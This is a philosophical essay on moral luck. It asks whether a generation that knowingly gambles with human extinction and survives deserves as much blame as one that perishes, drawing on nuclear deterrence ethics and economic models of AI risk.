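# Moral luck and the blame due to a generation that gambles with human extinction and survives

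## Two civilizations that take the same risk

Moral luck occurs when something outside the control of a person or group changes the moral judgment they deserve. Philosophers have mostly studied it through small examples, such as careless drivers and assassins who miss. The same puzzle arises on a far larger scale when a generation gambles with human extinction, meaning that, for some benefit, it knowingly creates or raises a chance that humanity will end. Unless the odds are very bad, humanity will probably survive such a gamble. Is a generation that gambled and survived as blameworthy as one that gambled and killed everybody?

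The paired case is a thought experiment about two civilizations of eight billion people each, neither aware of the other. The leaders of both are considering a project that could bring great wealth, and their scientists, working from the same evidence, put the chance that it will kill everyone at 10%. Both sets of leaders believe the figure. They have the same motives, hear the same objections, take the same precautions and go ahead. We assume for now that the possible gains did not justify the risk. Whether the project turns lethal depends on a chance event that nobody can influence. The event occurs in one civilization, where everyone dies, but not in the other, where people grow rich.

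The 10% risk is less outlandish than it may look. In *Endangering Humanity*, an argument for a new international crime, McKinnon (2017) notes that the Stern Review, a 2006 British study of the economics of climate change, used a 0.1% chance of human extinction per year. That compounds to about 9.5% over a century. The annual figure was an assumption rather than a measurement, but serious people have worked with a risk of this size.

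Blaming a civilization here means blaming the people who made the decision and the institutions through which they made it. McKinnon similarly limits who could be guilty of "postericide", her proposed crime of intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring humanity close to extinction. She expects that only group agents such as states and multinational companies could commit it, and she exempts ordinary people going about their daily lives. International courts try individuals, so prosecutors would still need principles connecting what the group did to particular people in it. Philosophers dispute whether a group itself can deserve blame, in addition to its members. We don't need to settle that dispute to compare the two civilizations, because they have the same structure. A minister or a company in one bears the same share of the blame as the counterpart in the other, unless the outcome makes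 a difference.

### The drivers and the control principle

Essays by Nagel and Bernard Williams gave the problem of moral luck its modern form. Nagel's *Moral Luck* (1979) describes a drunk driver whose car swerves on to the sidewalk. If he hits pedestrians, he is to blame for their deaths and will probably be charged with manslaughter. If nobody is there, he is guilty of a much less serious offence, and he and others will reproach him fairly mildly. Two drivers who differed only in whether the sidewalk happened to be empty would be equally reckless. In a milder example, a truck driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked kills a child who runs into his path. Had no child appeared, he would have blamed himself only slightly for the brakes.

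The truck driver is negligent because he failed to attend to a risk that he should have attended to. Recklessness is taking an unjustified risk while aware of it, and the leaders in the paired case are reckless, since they had accepted the 10% figure. McKinnon's definition also requires the agent to be conscious that the danger is impermissible and that there are reasons not to impose it on others. Leaders who sincerely but wrongly thought the wealth was worth the risk might therefore not be reckless on her definition. They are still reckless on the first definition, which requires only that they knew of the risk and that it was in fact unjustified.

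What separates the two drunk drivers is outcome luck (also called resultant luck), which is luck in how an action turns out once someone has done it. Nagel distinguished three other kinds:

- Circumstantial luck is luck in the situations and choices that an agent happens to face. A man who led a harmless life in Argentina might have become a concentration camp officer if business had not taken him out of Germany in 1930.
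- Constitutive luck is luck in one's character, capacities and temperament.
- Causal luck is luck in the earlier events that determine what one does, and it leads straight into the problem of free will.

The paired case holds circumstantial, constitutive and causal luck fixed. Both civilizations face the same choice, with the same sort of people in charge and the same history, until the chance event occurs or fails to occur. Circumstantial luck does separate both from most past societies, since no eighteenth-century government could have run a 10% risk of ending humanity, however reckless its ministers were.

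Most people, before they think about cases like these, accept that luck should make no difference to blame. If someone steps on your toes because a third person shoved her, the urge to blame her goes away. If two drivers take every precaution and a dog runs in front of one of them, that driver may feel worse, but hardly anyone would say he had behaved worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) states the general principle that people can be morally assessed only for what depends on factors within their control. As a corollary, two people should not be assessed differently if everything else that distinguishes them comes from factors beyond their control. The paired case tests this control principle as it applies to blame. In that form, it says that two agents cannot differ in blameworthiness (or culpability), which is how much blame they deserve, if they differ only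 in what was outside their control.

The idea goes back to Kant, who held that a good will keeps its full worth even when it achieves nothing. Nagel supposes that Kant would have said the same of a bad will, so that whether it achieves its purpose is morally irrelevant. On that view, a reckless gamble is just as blameworthy when it hurts no one.

### Three claims that cannot all be true

Now set the control principle beside the reaction that many people will have to the paired case.

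1. The two civilizations differ only by luck.
2. Luck cannot change how much blame anyone deserves.
3. The civilization that perished is more to blame than the one that survived.

It is easy to believe each of three claims alone: that only luck separates the two civilizations, that luck cannot change blame (the control principle), and that the civilization that died out deserves a harsher verdict. But if the first two are true, the civilizations are equally to blame and the harsher verdict is a mistake. Anyone who wants to keep that verdict has to give up the control principle or find some difference between the civilizations besides luck. Real people often do differ in other ways. For example, a driver who kills someone may have been drunker or going faster than one who doesn't. The two civilizations were invented to rule out such differences.

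The harsher verdict is a stubborn prejudice. Adam Smith, whom Nagel quotes, thought that intentions alone should govern praise and blame, but noticed that people who agree with this in the abstract drop it when they meet a particular case. Nagel writes that in ordinary practice, overall culpability in cases of negligence and attempt seems to correspond to the product of the fault and the seriousness of the outcome. This can't be literally true, because any fault multiplied by zero harm is zero, and people do blame a drunk driver a little even when he gets home safely. But it fits well enough as a rough description. If ordinary practice were a good guide, the civilization that died out would be far more culpable than the one that survived, because the same recklessness would be multiplied by eight billion deaths.

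Nagel considered whether cases like these refute the control principle and thought that conclusion too quick. When people examine a new case in which someone lacked control, they find themselves persuaded that the lack of control matters there too, and are not merely working out what a theory implies. But the same reasoning extends to everything that shapes a leader's choices. Leaders do not choose their temperaments, the century they govern in, or the history that produced them, and if each of these is excluded in turn, nothing remains for which to blame them. The two civilizations would then be equally blameworthy only because neither was blameworthy at all. A critic who relies on the control principle to blame the survivors therefore also needs a reason to stop applying it before it excuses everyone. Nagel had no such reason to offer and believed that the problem, in a sense, has no solution.

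### Result, act, blame and penalty

People disagree over cases like this partly because they conflate several different judgments. Two of these are the ex ante judgment, based on what people could know when they chose, and the ex post judgment, which takes the result into account. Ex ante, the two gambles are identical, each with an expected toll of 800 million deaths (a tenth of eight billion), excluding anyone not yet born. Ex post, one gamble killed nobody and the other killed eight billion people.

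Nobody in the debate denies that the result is worse in the civilization that dies out. But that is a judgment about a state of the world, which can be bad without anyone being to blame, as it would be if an asteroid had caused the same deaths.

The gamble was wrong if the leaders ought not to have taken it. Judged by the evidence they had when they acted, the leaders of both civilizations acted wrongly or neither did, since they had the same evidence and did the same thing. Someone who judges acts by their actual consequences can disagree, and may even call the surviving civilization's gamble right.

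Blame applies to the people who acted, and someone can act wrongly without deserving it, for example through ignorance that was not her fault. The leaders in the paired case do not have that excuse. Some philosophers also distinguish the degree of blame an agent deserves from its scope, which is the number of things the agent is to blame for.

Other people impose the penalty, and their reasons may have little to do with what the offender deserves. American courts generally punish attempted murder less than murder. Yet the Model Penal Code, a template that American legal scholars drew up for legislators, prescribes equal punishment for at least some attempts and completed crimes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the argument over results and punishment back to Plato's *Laws*. A legislature might punish attempts less in order to balance deterrence against privacy, while believing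 that attempted murderers deserve as much blame as murderers. So a light sentence for the lucky driver is weak evidence about what he deserves, and the absence of any sentence can be even weaker evidence. McKinnon points out that national laws against drunk driving require no victim, whereas international criminal law, when she wrote, offered no precedent for a crime of endangerment. The leaders of the surviving civilization might go unpunished only because no statute covered what they did.

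If two civilizations take the same risk and only one survives, only the survivors' leaders could ever stand trial, even though they did no harm. Extinction, the worst possible outcome, leaves no one to punish and no one to do the punishing. Death is hardly a penalty here, since it falls equally on infants and on people who campaigned against the project.

### The losing side leaves no judges

The two drivers are a good model only up to this point. A single court can hear both of their cases, and the one who got home safely can read about the other in the next day's paper. The driver who killed someone is still alive to reproach himself, and the victim's relatives are alive to reproach him. Drivers also impose risk on one another more or less reciprocally, which is one reason McKinnon gives for not classing extinction-scale dangers with the risks of driving.

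In *The Fate of the Earth*, a book about nuclear war, Schell (1982) wrote that destroying a whole people also destroys most of those who would have mourned the victims, brought the perpetrators to justice, forgiven them or remembered what happened. When all of humanity is destroyed, "no one is left to respond." Schell connected this with Hannah Arendt's idea of radical evil, which she applied to crimes that people do not know how to punish or forgive. He suggested that evil becomes radical when it kills its victims and also wrecks the world that could have responded to their deaths. He concluded that people can respond to extinction only before it happens.

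The lost civilization can still deserve blame even though nobody is left to blame it, just as a murderer deserves blame even if nobody discovers the crime. The harsher verdict, if it is correct, can also be reached conditionally before the result is known. Nagel gives the example of someone who has left a bath running with a baby in it. As he runs up the stairs, he already knows that if the baby has drowned he has done something awful, and that if it has not he has merely been careless. The judgment after the fact follows from this conditional one. On the morning of the project, the leaders of both civilizations could likewise have judged that if it went wrong, they would have killed everyone, and in the civilization that perished nobody could make that judgment later.

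A civilization that gambles with its own extinction can be judged afterwards by its own members only if it survives. Suppose a hundred civilizations independently took the 10% gamble. About ninety would survive to judge their own gambles, and their historians would have no failed case to compare with the successful one. This is an observation selection effect, which also distorts what survivors can learn about how large the risk was. Unlike a typical jury trying a drunk driver, the survivors would also be benefiting from the gamble they were judging.

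## What makes a gamble with extinction unjustified

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) uses a taxi ride to show how easy some risks are to judge. Your driver reaches a bridge that has begun to lift and offers to jump the gap. This would save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing him, you and the two relatives beside you. You would refuse. If the driver jumped anyway and landed safely, he would still have taken the risk without good reason.

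The leaders in the paired case ran a risk ten times as large, with eight billion lives at stake. We have so far assumed that the wealth they sought did not justify it. But some risks to humanity must be acceptable, since everything people do carries a tiny one, and several serious writers have defended running a risk of a few percent or far more. To condemn a gamble, we need a standard that people can apply before anyone knows the result. Four candidates are the expected number of deaths, a maximum probability of extinction, a flat ban on staking humanity, and acceptability to each person exposed.

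### Counting expected deaths

Häggström calculates the expected death toll of a new AI model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. Eight billion people times one millionth is 8,000 deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. This is an average, since either everyone dies or no one does. By this standard, a gamble is unjustified if its expected harm exceeds its expected benefit, so a model that would save 10,000 lives might be justified.

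Häggström gives the sum serious weight, but he does not call the risk forbidden on that basis alone or say how large a benefit would make up for it. He is uneasy about multiplying a very small probability by a very large loss. Pascal argued in his wager that a chance of infinite reward outweighs any finite loss from believing in God, but such reasoning lets anyone who can describe a big enough prize or penalty win any argument. Expected death tolls can be abused in the same way once they include future people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated, on assumptions he considers conservative, that 10<sup>16</sup> people might yet live on Earth. A one-in-a-million risk of extinction then has an expected toll of ten billion. Some of his larger estimates, which include space settlement and digital minds, give trillions of expected deaths even at a probability of 10<sup>-30</sup>. Häggström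 reckons that his chance of setting off a global catastrophe whenever he crosses a street is higher than that, since a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped to start the First World War.

Whether a gamble with extinction is justified depends partly on how many people would otherwise live in the future. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, points out that humanity would have to last about a billion years, or ten million centuries, for 10<sup>16</sup> people to live on Earth. Even a one in a hundred million chance of lasting that long would require keeping the risk of extinction below about two in a million in every century. Suppose instead that other dangers carry a 20% risk per century, which is close to several researchers' estimates for this century. Humanity can then expect only about four more centuries. With ten billion people in each, that makes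 40 billion future lives. A one-in-a-million gamble would then lose 40,000 lives on average, rather than the ten billion it would lose if 10<sup>16</sup> people were expected.

None of this helps the leaders in the paired case, because ten percent is not a tiny probability and their expected toll of 800 million does not include anyone unborn. An expected-value calculation could still justify their gamble if the gain were large enough to outweigh 800 million expected deaths, even if the people who gained were not the people who bore the risk.

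### A ceiling on the risk

Someone who distrusts such trade-offs might instead set a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe. In *Should GPT exist?* (February 2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was spending a year working on safety at OpenAI, called this maximum a person's "Faust parameter". He defined it as the highest probability of existential catastrophe that the person would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He wrote that his own "might be as high as 0.02".

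Häggström describes Aaronson's 2% figure more broadly, as the risk of extinction below which Aaronson would not halt AI development, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. That is a different bargain from accepting the risk to satisfy humanity's curiosity, which does not make anyone safer. People also confused the risk Aaronson would accept with the risk he believed there was. When pressed, he wrote in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* that the AI race also had around a 2% chance of playing a central part in human extinction, and a similar or higher chance of playing a central part in saving humanity. He favoured continuing AI research, but "with extreme caution". Häggström declines to give his own figure, saying only that it is far above 10<sup>-30</sup> and far below the present risk from AI, which he puts in double-digit percentages. He thinks developers should have to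 show that the risk is small before they release anything.

A 2% ceiling allows a higher total risk when several people use it, or when one person uses it several times. Häggström warns that if it permits one release, it presumably permits the next one too, and each release by every rival company. If *N* independent gambles each carry a risk *r* of extinction, the chance that at least one causes extinction is 1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*N*</sup>. At 2% each, humanity has an 82% chance of surviving ten gambles. Its chance of surviving 35 is just over 49%, so by then extinction is more likely than survival. At the 10% of the paired case, that happens after seven gambles. To hold the total risk from 35 gambles to 2%, each could carry no more than about 0.06%, or one in 1,700.

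The limit on extinction risk has to apply to the combined risk of the whole series of gambles. Somebody would have to divide the permitted risk among companies, countries and generations, and nobody has the authority to do that. A generation that uses up all the permitted risk leaves none for its descendants, even if it survives.

The political scientist Joseph Nye, who once ran American policy on the spread of nuclear weapons, rejects this sort of arithmetic when it treats each year's risk of war as a separate toss of a coin. Nye (2023), in *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*, compares human decisions to loaded dice, because what happens on one throw changes the odds on the next. War was less likely in 1963, he argues, because the missile crisis of 1962 had frightened the leaders on both sides. He also recounts a common argument that a 1% risk over forty years becomes a 99% risk over eight thousand.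 (On the coin-toss assumption it is in fact about 87%.)

In an earlier article, The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022), Nye used a calculation by Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb. If the risk of nuclear war is 1% this year and each year's risk is 80% of the previous year's, the total risk for all time is only 5%. Nye thought that people could live moral lives with that probability. But the total stays that low only if people keep reducing the risk every year. If the annual risk stays constant, however small, nuclear war becomes almost certain over a long enough time. The odds can also get worse from one gamble to the next if each success makes people bolder.

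### Never staking everyone

Some writers object to betting humanity's survival at all, however these calculations turn out. The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that nobody may ever bet the existence of humanity as a whole. People may gamble with what is theirs and, within limits, with what belongs to others, but humanity belongs to no generation. He also thought that people can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil, so the prospect of a better life could never justify such a bet.

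Schell argued similarly in *The Fate of the Earth* that once people know a nuclear war might cause extinction, they have no right to gamble on it, because nobody gets a second chance after losing. He thought they should treat the possibility as a certainty. Nye quotes him as holding that people incur the full guilt of extinguishing the species merely by preparing to do it. If that is right, both civilizations in the paired case are fully guilty before the chance event occurs.

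A less absolute version comes from the theory of gambling. Writing on his blog Astral Codex Ten in reply to Aaronson, Scott Alexander imagined a gambler with $1,000 who can bet on coin tosses at even odds and guesses right 75% of the time. Betting everything on each toss gives the highest average total, about $7,600 after five tosses, but also a 76% chance of having nothing left. Under the Kelly criterion, a standard formula for sizing bets, the gambler would bet half his money each time. Alexander concludes that even a very good bet is not worth everything you have. Most technologies risk much less than everything, and society mostly recovered from leaded gasoline and thalidomide, but a technology that could destroy the world risks everything at once.

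Even Alexander does not conclude that people should never take such a bet, since the first vaccination had some absurdly small chance of creating a germ that killed everyone. Nye accepts that the living must treat the survival of future generations very carefully, but denies that this requires avoiding all risk. The main difficulty for Jonas and Schell is that no course of action has zero risk, so a ban on every risk of extinction rules out every option, including doing nothing. A civilization that never built telescopes and rockets, for example, would have no defence against an asteroid. Treating a possibility as a certainty makes things worse, because it leaves no reason to prefer a risk of one in a million to a risk of one in two.

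So anyone who supports a ban needs to say which risks are large enough to fall under it. The philosopher Henry Shue proposed three conditions for doing this without a precise probability, and McKinnon adopts them. The possible loss must be massive. It must also be significantly likely, in the sense that people understand how it would come about and can see the conditions for it building up. And preventing it must not take too many resources, given the size of the loss and the other important demands on them. Shue holds that when a danger meets all three conditions, people ought to ignore any further question about how probable it is.

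Climate change fits these conditions well, because scientists know how greenhouse gases warm the planet and can measure their accumulation. New technologies fit less well. McKinnon notes that there is far less evidence or reliable theory about catastrophes from artificial intelligence, nanotechnology or particle colliders. A project could then escape Shue's requirement about likelihood if nobody understood how it might kill people, and ignorance would become an excuse for going ahead. Häggström's demand that developers first show the risk to be small would close that gap, though it would also delay projects that turn out to be harmless. The leaders in the paired case believed their scientists' figure, so they can't plead ignorance, and prevention would have cost them wealth.

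### Acceptable to each person

Contractualists, who follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, object to adding up harms across people, as an expected toll does. They hold that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it, and they consider each person's objection separately. Johann Frick applied this view to risk in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), arguing that a policy must be justifiable to each person based on the prospects it gives that person beforehand. A vaccination campaign can be justified even though it will almost certainly kill a few children, as long as every child's prospects are better with the vaccine than without it.

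Everyone in the paired case faces a 10% chance of death in return for a good chance of wealth. A starving person might accept that gamble, but someone content with her life could reasonably refuse it, even if others were keen to accept.

This approach handles the risk to each person well but may miss something about extinction. A project that exposed each of the eight billion people alive to a separate 10% risk of death would almost certainly kill about 800 million and leave 7.2 billion alive. Each person's risk of death would be the same as in the leaders' project, so each would have the same complaint about that risk. Yet only the leaders' project could end humanity, and the people who would then never be born have no complaint to make. A contractualist can reply that living people care about what comes after them and have an interest in humanity continuing. Anyone who thinks that the end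 of humanity is a loss beyond the eight billion deaths will need that reply or some standard besides individual complaints.

Perhaps the leaders should have sought the consent of the people they put at risk. Doctors need a patient's informed consent, and Häggström considers extending this rule to projects that endanger everyone. If each person had a veto, nobody could carry out any large project, and the technological progress that has produced so much wealth would stop. But as the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson points out, people without a veto have not given informed consent, because no individual can opt out. Häggström settles for democratic consent instead, which would require voters who understood the risk and elections fought largely over it. That seems a sensible minimum, but it still allows a majority to expose a minority to the risk of death, along with children, who cannot vote.

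It may be too strict to require showing that each person benefits. Gerald Dworkin argued that a government that threatens nuclear retaliation must be able to show the people it puts at risk that the threat makes them better off on the whole. Kavka, in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, answered that nobody applies so strict a rule to quarantine, which confines sick people for the sake of others, or to cars, which endanger people who do not drive. He thought that benefits to some groups could justify a practice if they sufficiently outweighed the losses to others. His examples are less severe than the paired case, though, because a society can release and compensate people it has quarantined but can't do anything for people it has wiped out.

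### Gambles against a greater danger

The leaders in the paired case wanted to get rich, whereas a government that keeps nuclear weapons usually claims to be preventing something terrible, and that changes the comparison. Kavka analyses a situation in which a nation believes that only a sincere threat of retaliation will reliably prevent its rival from attacking or from dominating the world by nuclear blackmail. Carrying out the threat would kill many millions of innocent people and might put enough fallout, ash and dust into the atmosphere to destroy the human race. The nation hopes never to carry it out, but accepts some chance that it will.

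Many moral traditions condemn threatening to do something wrong, even to deter an attack, on the principle that it is wrong to intend what it would be wrong to do. Kavka thinks the principle fails for deterrent threats. People normally form an intention because they want to carry it out, but somebody who forms one to deter an attack hopes never to have to. Kavka defends such a threat only if it is very likely to work, if the offence it deters is both unjust and extremely harmful, and if a weighing of harms and probabilities clearly favours it. He thinks it can then be permissible to impose the risk on innocent people, and compares this to throwing a stick of dynamite out of a window when it is about to explode in the room, even though it might injure a passer-by. It would be nobler to stay and face the explosion, but he does not think it would be wrong to throw the dynamite.

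Anthony Kenny's *The Logic of Deterrence* (1985) separates two objections to nuclear weapons. The first is that deterrence is murderous, because it requires everyone in the chain of command to be willing to massacre civilians on order. If so, Kenny says, governments must give it up whatever the odds. The second is that deterrence is dangerous, and Kenny accepts that critics who argue this have to compare deterrence with the alternatives.

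He sets out a calculation that a defender of deterrence might offer. Suppose that nuclear war is ten times as bad as Soviet domination, that disarming makes domination virtually certain, and that keeping the weapons carries a 1% risk of war. Deterrence then has an expected harm of 0.1 (1% of 10), against 1 for disarmament, and looks ten times as rational. This conclusion depends heavily on how much worse war is than domination. If war were a hundred times as bad, the two policies would have equal expected harm. If it were a thousand times as bad, as many people would say of a war that ended humanity, deterrence would be ten times worse than disarmament.

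Besides objecting to the ratio, Kenny argues that the likelihood of war, unlike that of a storm, depends on what each side decides, so a government that treats its own future choices as mere risks is evading responsibility for them. A country that has disarmed can avoid nuclear attack by surrendering, so it mainly risks humiliation and conquest. He also uses Pascal's reasoning to argue that a country should give up its nuclear weapons whatever the probabilities, because the worst result of keeping them is so much worse than the worst result of giving them up.

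That last argument works only if disarmament can't lead to nuclear war. Nye thinks it might, because a country that disarms alone could embolden an aggressor and end up both conquered and destroyed. If both policies could end in catastrophe, probabilities matter again. Nye defends deterrence only on the conditions that governments accept self-defence as a just but limited cause, never treat nuclear weapons as normal ones, and keep reducing both the near-term risk of war and their reliance on the weapons. He also insists that they think through the consequences properly, and calls failing to do so "culpable negligence".

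Suppose that a civilization faces a 5% chance of extinction and could remove it with a project that carries a 2% risk of its own. Going ahead would lower the total risk from 5% to 2%, so a flat ban on gambling with extinction would be perverse, since it would forbid the safer option. But this defence depends on the claim that nothing safer would work, and people who want to run the risk for other reasons have a strong motive to exaggerate the danger that the project would remove.

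### What AI might be worth

The most ambitious recent defences of running a risk of extinction concern artificial intelligence. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones treated the use of AI as a trade-off between growth and survival. A simplified calculation with figures like his shows what the answer depends on. Suppose that AI raises incomes by 10% a year and carries a 1% risk of extinction each year people use it. They can stop at any time and keep the income they have reached. Suppose also that a year of life at today's income is worth six times as much as a year's consumption at today's level.

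If well-being rises with the logarithm of income, every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being. Using AI for *T* years then gives an expected well-being of *e*<sup>−0.01*T*</sup> × (6 + 0.1*T*). The first factor is the chance of survival, which falls over time, and the second is the survivors' well-being, which rises. Expected well-being is highest at 40 years, when incomes are about 55 times as high and humanity has run a one-in-three risk of extinction.

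The acceptable risk is much lower if extra money loses its value faster. Suppose that well-being is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is income as a multiple of today's. Well-being is still 6 at the start, but it can never go above 7. People should then stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of just over 4%, and should not take more than a one-in-seven risk even for unlimited wealth. Jones found that tolerance for risk rises sharply again if AI also lengthens lives, because people then stand to gain years of life as well as lose them. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concluded that risks of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even higher risks.

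These calculations support the leaders' choice in the paired case more than one might expect. On the logarithmic assumption, a 10% risk of extinction is worth taking if success would permanently double everyone's income. But this assumes that incomes would not grow without the gamble. With ordinary growth of 2% a year, they would double anyway in about 35 years. Winning would then make the doubling come sooner, mostly benefiting people now alive, while losing would take everything from their descendants as well.

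The prospect of longer lives is central to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026), which weighs the case for building AI systems that far surpass human intelligence. Bostrom likens the project to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, ordinary ageing and disease, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. To people who warn that if anyone builds such a system everyone will die, he replies that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" (quoted in Jack Clark's newsletter *Import AI 445*, 2026).

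In Bostrom's simplest model, launching superintelligence raises life expectancy at any risk of catastrophe up to 97%. For example, someone might have 40 years left but live for 1,400 if the project succeeded. A 3% chance of 1,400 years averages out to 42 years, slightly more than she has now. But the model considers only life expectancy, and a longer average life does not by itself make a 97% risk acceptable. His fuller models allow for improvements in safety over time, the lower value people may place on very distant years, and differences in quality of life. He still finds that high risks are often worth accepting. For many settings he recommends moving quickly towards the capability and then pausing briefly before full deployment ("swift to harbor, slow to berth", in the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, 2026).

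A cruder calculation shows why the pace matters so much. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's population. If superintelligence would have saved all of them, and we count only people who are already alive, a year's delay is worth it only if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least 0.75 percentage points. If we also count the 40 billion future people who remained even under a 20% risk per century, the delay needs to lower the risk by only about an eighth of a percentage point.

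In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom deliberately leaves out future people. He takes a person-affecting stance, which here means asking only what is good for people who already exist. The posted version opens by warning that he has set aside concern for humanity's survival as such, along with other factors needed for an overall verdict. In what appears to be his own reply to a reader of the paper, he writes that he would not defend the person-affecting stance as the correct one, all things considered. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström nevertheless reads the paper as mostly in favour of rushing, and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

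Comparing the gamble to risky surgery makes sense for each individual but is misleading for humanity as a whole. Without some medical revolution, everyone alive today will die, but their children will replace them. The gamble might save people who would otherwise die, but it puts the whole species at risk. Surgical patients have also agreed to their operations. Someone who would rather live an ordinary lifespan and leave the world to her grandchildren has not agreed to the gamble, and Bostrom's averages do not account for her refusal.

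His argument and Jones's therefore depend on the benefits being enormous and reaching the people who run the risk, and on no slower or safer route delivering most of them. The loss of future generations must also count for little, or the project must protect those generations from something worse. Whether these premises hold for AI is debatable, and a leader who sincerely and reasonably believed them would be a poor example of recklessness.

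To remove that excuse from the leaders in the paired case, suppose from here on that their project would not lengthen anyone's life or avert any other danger. Suppose also that they know of a safer version that would bring the same wealth five years later, and that many of the people they endanger object. Even on the logarithmic assumption, someone with forty years to live would do better to wait five years for a 55-fold rise in income than to accept a 10% chance of death to have it now. The leaders expose everyone to five times the risk that Aaronson would accept, for wealth they could have had without it. They risk humanity's existence for a mere improvement, which Jonas thought nothing could justify, and they cannot defend the choice to the people who would rather have waited. Someone who rejects any one of these standards can still find that the leaders of both civilizations acted wrongly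 when they went ahead.

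## The argument that survival leaves blame unchanged

The leaders of both civilizations in the paired case acted wrongly by going ahead. The argument for blaming the two sets of leaders equally runs as follows:

1. Both sets of leaders had the same evidence and motives and made the same choice.
2. Everything that has differed between them since then follows from a chance event that neither could influence.
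3. Two agents who differ only in what was outside their control deserve the same degree of blame.
4. So the two sets of leaders deserve the same degree of blame.
5. The leaders who brought about the extinction deserve a great deal of blame.
6. So the leaders who survived deserve just as much.

The thought experiment guarantees the second premise, and few people would dispute the fifth. The argument depends mostly on the third, the control principle. But a critic might attack the first premise instead, by objecting that the leaders did not do the same thing, since some wiped out humanity and the others didn't.

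The legal philosophers Enoch and Marmor, in *The Case Against Moral Luck*, consider this objection in the case of two drunk drivers, Arnold and Brian, who both run a red light. Arnold meets nobody, while Brian kills a pedestrian. Brian killed someone and Arnold did not, but any action has many true descriptions, and people are not morally responsible for what they did under all of them. If Brian's victim had been about to discover a cure for AIDS, Brian would have prevented the cure, but we would hardly hold him responsible for millions of deaths. To blame Brian more than Arnold, we need a reason to hold him responsible for a killing as well as for reckless driving, and Enoch and Marmor think any such reason would already assume that luck affects blame.

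A critic can reply that nobody could have foreseen the lost cure, whereas the leaders knew exactly what might go wrong. Enoch and Marmor agree that foresight matters. They hold a drunk driver responsible for a death because it is the kind of harm that drunk driving causes, and they excuse a careful driver whose victim steps out unexpectedly. But Arnold could have foreseen a death as easily as Brian could. The leaders of both civilizations also had the same 10% figure, so foresight gives us no reason to blame one group more than the other.

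In everyday speech, luck usually means that something improbable happened, but in this debate it means only that something happened outside the agent's control. The survivors' escape can therefore be credited to luck even though the odds were nine to one in their favour.

Enoch and Marmor do not try to prove the control principle, but they think it plausible enough that "one would need very strong reasons to discard it". They challenge opponents to find two agents who differ only in luck and yet clearly differ in how much blame they deserve. In 2019 Enoch offered more direct support, using the example of a basketball coach who must choose a player to take the last shot of a tied game. We can judge whether she chose sensibly without knowing whether the ball went in, so we can presumably judge the morality of a choice without knowing its outcome. He added that how well someone acted in her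 circumstances is a better guide to her future conduct than whether she happened to succeed.

### More things to be blamed for

In *Taking Luck Seriously* (2002), Michael Zimmerman accepts that luck can affect which events people are to blame for (the scope of their responsibility) but denies that it affects how much blame they deserve (its degree). Hartman, in *Against Luck-Free Moral Responsibility*, explains that on this view a drunk driver who kills a pedestrian is responsible for more events than if she had only hit a kerb, but is no more blameworthy. On Zimmerman's view, the leaders of the civilization that died out are likewise to blame for eight billion deaths and the end of human history, and the survivors' leaders are not, but the first group deserves no more blame than the second. So on this view the paired case is not the example that Enoch and Marmor asked for, though it might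 look like one.

Both sets of leaders are to blame for deciding to gamble, exposing everyone to a 10% risk of death, overriding people who objected and refusing to wait for the safer version. The leaders whose gamble failed are also to blame for the extinction. Zimmerman can therefore agree with much of what people want to say about them, including that they destroyed humanity and it was their fault.

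Leaders whose gamble kills people are to blame for more than leaders whose gamble does not, but they are no more to blame, because the deaths don't reveal another decision, a worse motive or a greater disregard for other people. This distinction can seem like a trick, since a burglar who robs ten houses is surely worse than one who robs a single house. But the burglar decided to steal ten times, and each decision reflects badly on him, whereas the leaders decided once. Enoch and Marmor are stricter than Zimmerman even about the scope of blame, since they hold that responsibility for consequences depends only on what the agent could have assessed beforehand.

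Even if a generation that survives its gamble deserves as much blame as one that dies from it, that blame might be mild. If a gamble that hurts nobody deserves only a reprimand, then by the same argument it deserves only a reprimand when it kills everyone. Someone who accepts the control principle must decide whether to judge the survivors more harshly or the dead more leniently.

Taleb and Sandis (2013) argue in *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events* that a reckless driver takes on the risk of manslaughter. If he kills someone, he is responsible for the death, and if he doesn't, he is responsible for having opened himself up to causing it, which is "just as bad from a purely ethical point of view". They reject the view that the driver who kills is guilty of something worse than the one who doesn't, and also the view, which they attribute to Kantians, that both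 are liable only for reckless driving. Applied to extinction, their position implies that the leaders of a generation that gambled and survived did something as bad as ending humanity.

Taleb and Sandis assert, more than they argue, that opening yourself up to causing a disaster is always as bad as causing it. If so, a 1% gamble with extinction seems to be as bad as a 99% gamble. They say that the worse the possible disaster, the smaller the probability needed to make the act immoral. That determines when a gamble becomes wrong, but not how much worse it gets as the odds worsen. Their claim that the two are equally bad needs to be qualified, and is more plausible if limited to comparing gambles with the same odds.

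A different comparison gives a better reason to blame the survivors' leaders harshly. Suppose a man puts one bullet in a ten-chamber revolver, points it at a stranger and pulls the trigger for money, but the chamber is empty. Few people would let him off with a reprimand, though he hurt nobody. The leaders did much the same to eight billion people at once. Lucky drunk drivers may get off lightly partly because a single drunken trip usually carries a much smaller risk and is a familiar failing.

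Taleb and Sandis's main proposal helps less. They want anyone who exposes others to harm to be exposed to some of it too, as in Hammurabi's law that a builder must die if his house collapses and kills its owner. Such a rule deters careless builders and stops those it doesn't deter from building again. But the leaders in the paired case already faced death if their project failed, and that did not stop them. Their deaths would also protect no one, because everyone they endangered would die too.

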